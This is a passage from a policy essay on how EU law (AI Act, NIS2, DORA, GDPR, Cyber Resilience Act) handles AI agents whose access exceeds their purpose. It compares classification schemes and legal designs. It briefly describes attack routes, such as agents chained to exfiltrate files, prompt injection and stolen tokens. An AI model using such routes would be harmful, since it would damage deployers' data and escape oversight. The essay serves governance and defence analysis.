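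Technical standards will not close this gap soon. Nannini and colleagues report that none of the 41 standards planned under the Cyber Resilience Act is specifically for AI agents. The general ones cover matters such as authentication and access control but not prompt injection. Most of these are not due until 30 October 2027, six weeks before the full requirements apply. The group working on standards for web browsers left out browsers with built-in agents because it thought the technology was too new to standardise.

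**NIS2** has a much greater effect on the ticket agent. This cybersecurity directive covers sectors such as energy, health care and cloud computing, and generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and assets above €10 million. It requires access control, among other measures. For cloud companies and data centres, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 adds that they must assign access rights according to least privilege, and that their policies must cover access by other computer systems as well as by people.

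A hosting company with 80 employees would therefore probably break EU law if it gave version B permission to delete servers that the agent only needs to restart. This is a serious problem for the critics, because the clearest example of an agent in too low a tier is already subject to a rule about its access. The duty also falls on the company that issues the credential, which is better placed than the agent's provider to know what the credential gives access to.

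NIS2 still leaves gaps, since a hosting company with 20 employees would usually be exempt and authorities supervise many medium-sized companies only after receiving evidence of a problem. Least privilege limits direct permissions more reliably than indirect effects. For example, an inspector could approve version A's permission to label tickets without noticing that another program deletes servers when it reads one of those labels.

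DORA has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Its Article 9 requires them to limit access to what legitimate and approved functions need, which is close to a proportion test for credentials. Nannini and colleagues explain that contracts also pass DORA's requirements on to technology suppliers, potentially including companies that sell agents to banks. The Article 9 rule could therefore cover a bank's support agent but not an identical agent at an online shop.

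**The GDPR** applies to a wider range of organisations, because nearly every agent handles some information about people. Its security duties cover accidental loss and destruction as well as leaks, so deleting a server that holds customer records can be a breach. It does not protect a company's engineering drawings or code unless they contain personal data.

Spain's data protection authority has already applied the GDPR to agents in a way that considers what they can access. According to Nannini and colleagues, its guidance of 18 February 2026 advises that an agent should not do all three of these things without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects individuals. This test builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", whose last item was a way to send information out. Meta later broadened that item to cover any ability to change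 things, and the Spanish authority adapted Meta's version for data protection.

Both versions read messages from strangers and may find sensitive data in them. Version A applies a label, which usually has little effect on anyone, but version B can delete a server full of people's records. The Spanish guidance would therefore give the hosting company a reason to supervise version B more closely, even though both versions have the same stated purpose. The guidance comes from one national authority and applies only where personal data is involved, but it shows that regulators can consider an agent's access without changing its tier under the AI Act.

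**The Product Liability Directive** applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was negligent. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a financial agent that relies on outdated prices and causes its client a large loss. This example may overstate the protection, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data not used professionally. A purely financial loss does not by itself give a right to compensation. A retailer whose online shop disappears with version B's deleted server would have to rely on its contract or national law.

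### A firm that falls between the laws

The exceptions in these laws can overlap. Suppose a design firm with 20 employees uses an online agent to organise its drawings. The agent's credential also lets it delete the archive, which contains drawings that belong to clients but no personal data.

The agent has no purpose listed in Annex III. The firm is too small for NIS2 and does not work in finance. The GDPR does not cover the drawings, and the Cyber Resilience Act may not apply because the agent is purely an online service. If the agent deletes the archive, the Product Liability Directive offers no compensation for files used at work. Clients still have contracts and ordinary negligence law, but these usually help only after the loss and may not reveal in advance that the agent has too much access.

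How serious this gap is depends partly on who suffers the loss. The design firm has good reason to protect its own drawings, and lawmakers do not normally regulate every way a company could damage its own property. The firm has less reason to protect a client's drawings, particularly if its contract limits its liability. PocketOS was in a similar position, since the car rental firms that relied on its software had no say in what its coding agent could access.

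The fourth premise is therefore false if it means that no other EU law deals with an agent's access. But no single law covers all agents, and some agents with dangerous access fall outside all five.

### Security as a job for other laws

Defenders of the tiers can object more fundamentally that lawmakers deliberately left most security problems to security law. The AI Act's stated aim is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and Annex III concentrates on uses that endanger them, many of which involve decisions about individuals. On this view, Version B is outside the high-risk class because the class was not meant to cover the danger of a deleted server.

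The Act itself supports this reading, since one of the factors in Article 7 is how far existing EU law already prevents or reduces the risks of a use. Gardhouse and colleagues accept a similar division for privacy, where the GDPR provides most of the protection and the AI Act supplements it. They also suggest that governments draw on existing areas of law, such as contract law, tort law and financial regulation, to govern the places where agents operate.

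Dividing the work this way is simpler for a hosting company. It already has to manage access for its engineers, ordinary programs and suppliers, and it can apply the same rules to AI instead of writing a separate set. Those rules would also cover the theft of Drift's tokens, which did not depend on the product being an AI agent.

If this objection is right, the formula max(U, R) misrepresents what the tiers are for. They are supposed to measure U, while other laws deal with R. Saying that the Act under-rates version B would then be misleading, just like saying that a food hygiene certificate under-rates a restaurant's fire risk.

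However, these subjects overlap in the AI Act. It requires high-risk systems to be secure against attackers, and its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property. Security failures can also violate fundamental rights, for example when an agent sends someone's medical records to a stranger. The European Parliament's research note says the Act regulates AI systems "according to the risks they pose", so a reader could easily think that "not high-risk" describes an agent's overall danger.

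A division of labour also works only if somebody is responsible for each part. The objection is largely convincing for a medium-sized hosting company or a bank, because NIS2 or DORA already requires them to limit access. For the small design firm, no equivalent law covers what the AI Act leaves out.

### How far "systematically" is justified

"Systematically" can describe the design of a rule or its results. A survey that covers income but not savings will understate the wealth of everyone with savings. The mistake comes from the survey's design, so it will recur whenever someone repeats the survey. But the survey may be accurate for most people if few of them have savings.

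Annex III similarly gives an agent no higher tier for having a wider reach, so two agents with the same unlisted purpose get the same tier even if only one can delete a company's data. Reading the rules more carefully or filling out the paperwork more honestly would not fix this. If the tiers are supposed to measure overall danger, the word "systematically" is justified in this sense.

The evidence does not justify the argument as a claim about what happens in practice. Nobody knows what share of agents have both an unlisted purpose and dangerous access, and many harmless assistants could fall in the high-risk class because they are marketed broadly. Most dangerous agents may be used by banks, cloud companies and other organisations whose access controls the law already regulates. In that case, the AI Act's tiers could often be wrong about an agent's danger without leaving many people unprotected.

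## Ways to classify agents by reach, and what they cost

To take an agent's reach into account, a law would need a grading method that companies can apply without years of analysis. Two existing sets of rules for ordinary software come close to providing one, and a scheme designed for agents appeared in July 2026.

### Critical software in the United States

In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity, which told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to define critical software. NIST's *EO-critical software*, a glossary entry, gives the result. Software is critical if one of its components, or a component it directly depends on, has at least one of these attributes:

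- Its design has it run with elevated privilege or manage privileges.
- It has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources.
- Its design has it control access to data or to operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment.
- It performs a function critical to trust.
- It operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

NIST explains that the definition rests on the software's own properties, not its context of use. Annex III of the AI Act instead classifies AI systems mostly by the context in which they are used.

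Version B of the ticket agent has the second attribute because its administrator credential gives it privileged access to servers. Version A has none of the attributes as long as it can only read and label tickets. The definition therefore separates the two agents, but it would miss version A's indirect route to the servers, through a deployment program that changes them when a ticket is labeled "approved". The program depends on version A's labels, not the reverse.

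The definition also has only two grades, so an agent that can restart one test server and an agent that can delete every customer's data both count as critical. NIST discussed a phased introduction with other agencies because the definition is broad and the software market is large and complex.

### Important and critical products in the EU

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts certain products in stricter classes. Under Article 7(2) of that law, every category of "important" product must meet at least one of two criteria:

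- The product primarily performs functions critical to the cybersecurity of other products, networks or services. The law's examples are securing authentication and access, preventing and detecting intrusions, protecting end points such as laptops, and protecting networks.
- The product performs a function with a significant risk of adverse effects, judged by their intensity and by its ability to disrupt, control or damage many other products, or to harm its users' health, security or safety, through direct manipulation. The examples are central system functions, including network management, configuration control, virtualisation and the processing of personal data.

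Annexes III and IV of the Cyber Resilience Act then list the categories.

| Class | Categories | Examples | Who normally checks the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed | – | A news app | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | 19 | Password managers, operating systems, network management systems, smart home assistants | The manufacturer if it follows recognised standards or certification schemes, otherwise an outside body |
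| Important, class II | 4 | Firewalls, and hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine | An outside body |
| Critical | 3 | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An outside body, or a certification scheme if the Commission requires one |

All of these products must meet the same basic security requirements, and the class mostly changes how strictly someone checks them. A product in the wrong class must therefore still meet those requirements, whereas an AI system just below the AI Act's high-risk threshold is exempt from nearly all of that law's requirements.

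A product belongs to a listed category only if it has that category's "core functionality". Version B's ability to control and damage many servers therefore does not by itself place it in a category, even though the second criterion might seem to cover it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), which describes the categories in technical terms, explains that being able to perform a listed function is not enough. A smartphone contains an operating system and perhaps a password manager, but it is generally not classified as either.

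Version B's core functionality is handling tickets, so it would probably be unlisted. This is odd because software for managing privileged accounts is in class I, so the program that issues version B's administrator credential would face stricter checks than the agent that uses it.

The classes might have developed differently. In the European Union's first draft of the law, which the Commission proposed in 2022, the criteria for adding categories included four attributes that closely match the first four in NIST's definition. One was privileged access to networking or computing resources. The final Article 7(2) drops all four, and lawmakers adopted a test based on function instead of privilege. Version B might have stayed outside the categories even under the draft, because the draft used these attributes to choose categories, not to classify individual products.

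### A scoring scheme for agents

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a scheme for organisations that build their own agents. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The table gives the condition for the top score on each dimension and the scores Liu and colleagues assign to a typical agent that calls outside tools.

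| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous autonomous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Power to execute full transactions | 2 |
| System reach | Access across domains or to third-party systems | 3 |
| Blast radius | Possible harm to the whole enterprise or the public | 2 |
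| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 2 |
| Control authority | Command of a fleet of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated data or the company's most valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combining data across sessions or drawing inferences from it | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes by which data can leave | 3 |

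The scores add up to 25, and 25 ÷ 12 is about 2.08. The agent goes into Tier 3, the highest.

It would do so even with a much lower average, because a single 3 on any dimension is enough for Tier 3. The top level on a separate five-step scale of autonomy, at which the user can only watch, is also enough. An agent is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and in Tier 1 only if every score is 1. The average never changes the result, because any agent with an average above 1 has at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out Tier 1. Lowering the tool-using agent's two 3s to 2s would reduce its average only to 1.92 but would move it down a tier.

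Liu and colleagues intend this effect, arguing that no number of harmless properties should cancel out a dangerous one. In their example, a decision support system averages only 1.42 but is still in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data. The tiers determine the recommended controls, from documentation and audit logs in Tier 1 to outside validation, continuous monitoring and possibly board approval in Tier 3.

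Version B of the ticket agent resembles one of the scheme's examples of an autonomous agent, a customer service agent that resolves tickets independently. That example scores 28 in total and is in Tier 3. Version B would also score 3 for reversibility if the hosting company keeps no backups. Version A could plausibly score 2 or lower on everything. But its tickets contain customers' personal details, and an assessor who counts those as regulated data would put it in Tier 3 too, the same tier as an agent that can delete servers.

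The scheme's designers acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and their own examples show that it can change an agent's tier. They describe transaction agents as software that executes payments and purchases, yet they give the typical one a 1 for action authority. Under the rubric, full power to execute transactions scores a 3, which would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. They also expect a coding tool that only suggests the next few words to be in Tier 1, but their own scores put one in Tier 2.

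### Three designs for a law

These schemes suggest at least three ways to bring reach into a law on agents.

A lawmaker could give every agent one tier for its purpose and another for its reach, and apply the higher. Under this legal version of the max(U, R) rule, the CV screener would stay high-risk and version B would become high-risk too. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, discusses a related proposal by Yousefi and colleagues, the "Risk Jump", which would make any highly autonomous system high-risk, whatever its area of use. Nugteren thinks the principle deserves serious consideration but would not treat autonomy as a yes-or-no property. The assessment should reflect how far an agent acts on its own initiative and the scope and sensitivity of its tools, since an agent that queries a search engine is very different from one with access to financial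 systems.

A proportion test, adapted from the Chemical Weapons Convention, would compare each of an agent's permissions with the agent's stated purpose. The company would have to justify or remove any permission that purpose doesn't require. Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act already contains a small test of this kind, which requires products to process only the data, "personal or other", that their intended purpose makes necessary. It is unclear whether this would limit a permission to delete a server, since the requirement covers data, not actions in general.

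The proportion test detects excess access, which is different from dangerous access. A third agent, built to retire old servers, would pass because it needs permission to delete them, but its mistakes could be as damaging as version B's. A company could also rewrite version B's purpose as "server management" to justify the credential, though customers and supervisors would then at least know what the agent does.

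A catch-all duty, modelled on export control, would need no tiers. A deployer would have to limit or safeguard an agent's access if it knew the access could seriously harm other people. Knowledge would have the broad meaning it has in American export law, so a deployer could not avoid the duty by choosing not to find out about the risk.

| Design | Version A | Version B | What someone has to establish |
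|---|---|---|---|
| Higher of a purpose tier and a reach tier | Lower tier, since neither its purpose nor its reach is high | High-risk because of its reach | What the agent could seriously damage |
| Proportion test | Passes, though the company may have to remove the "approved" label | Fails until the company removes the permission to delete | Which permissions the job needs |
| Catch-all duty | No duty, unless the company knows that a label can trigger server changes | The company must limit or safeguard the access | What the company knew or avoided finding out |

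If the hosting company replaced version B's credential with one that permits only restarts, the agent would pass the proportion test. Its reach tier would probably fall, and the catch-all duty might no longer apply. Under each design, the company would have a reason to narrow the agent's access in this way, which it does not have under Annex III.

The catch-all duty places the least burden on companies whose agents do nothing dangerous, because they would have no forms to fill in. It is also the easiest to evade or miss. PocketOS apparently did not realise that a token for managing web domains could delete its database. A court would have to decide whether leaving such a token on a developer's machine, without checking what it permits, counts as knowledge.

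### Too many agents in the top tier

Most useful agents have tools, so a rule based on reach could put most of them under the strictest requirements. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score, four are in Tier 3 and none are in Tier 1. If nearly every agent is in the top tier, supervisors can no longer use the tier to decide which agents to focus on.

A rule that puts an agent in Tier 3 for a single score of 3 tends to catch many agents when there are many dimensions. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and the scores are independent. The chance that it avoids a 3 on all of them is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so about 72% of agents would end up in Tier 3. Real scores tend to rise together, which would make that share smaller.

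Liu and colleagues reply that strict early checks lead to products that last, and that companies will have to follow the rules eventually. They mention that Britain's National Health Service introduced voice software that takes notes for doctors, despite its high-risk features, and found it very useful. But critics of strict tiers could equally cite this example and ask whether heavier requirements might have delayed the software.

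A better reply is to define the top tier more narrowly. A law could require two conditions together, such as an irreversible action and possible harm to many people outside the company. With the same invented figures, only 1% of agents would meet both. But the tier would miss some dangerous agents, such as one that sends a patient's medical file to a stranger, because the harm is irreversible but affects only one person.

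Lawmakers could also lower the cost of being in the top tier by following the Cyber Resilience Act's approach. All agents would have the same basic duty to limit access, and only those with a wide reach would need an outside check. A company whose harmless agent was wrongly placed in the top tier would then pay for that check, but not for a new compliance programme.

Basing the tier on the highest score also gives little credit for safeguards. If two independent reviewers checked version B's actions, its expected loss and its autonomy score under ARC would fall sharply, but the agent would stay in Tier 3 because a wrong deletion could still harm the public. The hosting company would therefore have less reason to pay for the reviewers.

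### A new tier after every permission change

Liu and colleagues advise organisations to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change, and administrators change permissions often. If a company has 40 agents and changes each one's access five times a month, it would need 200 reassessments a month. At two hours each, they would take 400 hours, or the full working time of two or three people.

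The company could avoid most of this work by setting a ceiling on each agent's permissions in advance. For version B, the ceiling might be restarting servers that have an open ticket. Access to a second ticket queue would fall within that ceiling, but permission to delete would exceed it and require a new assessment. If one change in 50 exceeds a ceiling, the company would do four assessments a month, taking eight hours in total. Software could check each new permission against the ceiling.

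EU product law has a similar idea in "substantial modification". Under the Cyber Resilience Act, this means a change made after a product reaches the market that affects its compliance with the basic security requirements or alters the intended purpose for which it was assessed. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (27 July 2026) announces non-binding guidance that explains the term, among other subjects, and includes 67 practical examples. The concept does not fit credentials well, because a customer who issues a new key has not changed the product.

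Ceilings also have a gap. An automatic comparison would miss version A's indirect route through the deployment program, because that route opened without any change to version A's permissions. To catch such routes, the company would have to repeat the full analysis from time to time, and the results would be out of date in between.

Nugteren also raises the problem that agents with memory may change their behaviour as they work. The AI Act treats a modification as a separate event, and Nugteren wants guidance on when gradual learning counts as a modification. A limit on reach helps because it applies however the agent's behaviour changes, as long as the agent cannot extend its own access.

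### One agent split into several

A company could try to stay below a reach threshold by dividing one powerful agent into several weaker ones. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems already treat linked agents together, but only if those agents together serve a high-risk purpose. Nugteren points out that this leaves out separately controlled agents whose interaction creates a risk that isn't part of any agent's purpose.

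ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, so including harmless agents can't lower the group's tier. However, this rule doesn't account for danger that comes from the combination. Suppose one agent reads customers' private files, another reads messages from strangers, and a third sends emails. Each might score no higher than 2, which would put the group in Tier 2. But if the agents pass text to one another, an attacker could use them to steal the files, just as with a single agent that did all three.

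The same can happen with the models inside agents. Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures are weak evidence about today's agents, but testing each model separately would have missed the problem.

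According to Nugteren, Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns that when agents interact, risks can arise across the whole system and one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others.

A law could address this by requiring assessors to measure the joint reach of all agents that can pass work to one another. On a reach graph, the assessor would start from all of these agents at once and follow the arrows. But many agents in a large company may be connected somehow, so the company could end up with one very large group in the top tier.

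Splitting a system into separate agents can also improve security. If the agent that reads strangers' messages has no access to servers, and a separate program checks every restart request against fixed rules, the system is harder to attack. A sensible rule would count the parts separately only if they limit one another, so two agents that carry out each other's requests without checking them should count as one.

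Supervisors would still struggle to assign blame after an accident. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task in 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in only 14.2%.

### Providers who never see the credentials

A provider classifies its product before deployers add their credentials. If a reach tier worked like the present tiers, the provider of version A could either comply with the strictest rules as a precaution or forbid deployers from connecting it to anything useful.

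The deployer is the obvious party to hold the reach duties. Nugteren similarly recommends that responsibility for testing how agents interact go to whoever can see the relevant facts. This arrangement suits a proportion test and a catch-all duty, because both concern access that the deployer controls. It suits the higher-tier design less well, because if a hosting company's new credential made an agent high-risk, someone would have to write the technical documentation for a product the company did not build.

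Deployers would need help from providers. Nugteren notes that buyers have no standard way to state their requirements for such agents before a purchase or to check afterwards that the agents meet them. A provider could publish the minimum permissions for each of its agent's functions and ship the agent with a credential template that grants only those permissions. It could also state a maximum, such as "do not give this agent permission to delete servers". The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to tell users about foreseeable circumstances that may create significant cybersecurity risks, and to explain how changes to a product can affect the security of data.

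A small design firm may not read or understand those instructions. For such firms, safe default settings would probably help more than a legal duty to analyse access. The provider can set those defaults without knowing anything about a particular customer.

### Reach that nobody can compute exactly

An agent can reach more than its permissions show, and its exact reach is sometimes impossible to calculate. A company might therefore do everything the law requires and still put the agent in the wrong tier.

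Regulators rarely need an exact answer, though. An assessor could start from the few things whose loss would be serious, such as customers' servers, backups, payment accounts and medical records, and trace the routes that lead to them, instead of listing everything an agent can affect. At the hosting company, someone who asked which programs can delete a customer's server would find the deployment program, and then discover that it acts on ticket labels. This search is much smaller than a complete analysis of version A, and one result can be used for every agent in the company.

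Where the assessor cannot tell whether a route works, the law could presume that it does until the company shows otherwise or blocks it. This would overstate the reach of some harmless agents, but it would also give companies a reason to keep their systems simple enough to analyse. Large companies with old, tangled networks would bear most of the cost, but an attacker would also find the most routes in those networks.

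Forgotten credentials are harder to deal with. Nobody had assigned the token at PocketOS to the coding agent, and a search that starts from the database would find it only if the hosting provider's records listed every valid token. Even a careful assessment would therefore give only a minimum estimate of an agent's reach. This problem affects the proportion test less than it affects a tier, because removing one unnecessary permission helps even if others remain undiscovered.

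### What EU law allows

The Commission can add uses to Annex III of the AI Act by adopting a delegated act, without a new law. Under Article 7(1), the systems must be intended for use in an area that Annex III already lists, and they must pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as systems already on the list.

The condition on areas rules out a general tier based on reach. The archive agent at the small design firm, for example, works in none of the eight areas, so the Commission could not add it, no matter how much the agent can delete. Nugteren suggests that, when using this power, the Commission consider an autonomy threshold that applies regardless of area. Article 7(1) does not seem to permit that, although the Commission could consider autonomy and tool access when choosing new uses within the existing areas.

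The hosting company's case is different because critical digital infrastructure falls within one of those areas. The Commission could perhaps add administering servers for critical entities as a new use. It would have to show that the risk is comparable to that of the listed uses, which is easier for a hospital's records than for a retailer's online shop. A provider could still argue that its agent's purpose is handling tickets, so the wording would have to mention the agent's access to the servers.

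Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, a deadline they can extend by another three. The regulation amended Article 6 but left Article 7 unchanged.

A reach tier for all agents would therefore need new legislation. The Commission's report under Article 112, due by 2 August 2028, would be an occasion to propose it, since the report must consider whether Annex III needs new areas or broader ones. Lawmakers could borrow the wording of their ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent, which depends on foreseeable results and safeguards as well as purpose. A similar rule could cover agents whose credentials make serious harm to others reasonably foreseeable, unless the company has adequate safeguards. The hosting company's two reviewers would count towards its safeguards.

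A general proportion test or catch-all duty would also need legislation, because Article 7 only lets the Commission change a list of uses, not create new duties for deployers outside the high-risk class.

The Commission has more freedom under the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 7(3) lets it add categories to the important classes if they meet one of the two criteria, without limiting it to a fixed set of areas. Agents that manage the configuration of many other machines would seem to qualify. Manufacturers would normally get at least 12 months to prepare. But the category would cover only agents whose core functionality is managing those configurations, so a ticket agent with an administrator credential might again be left out.
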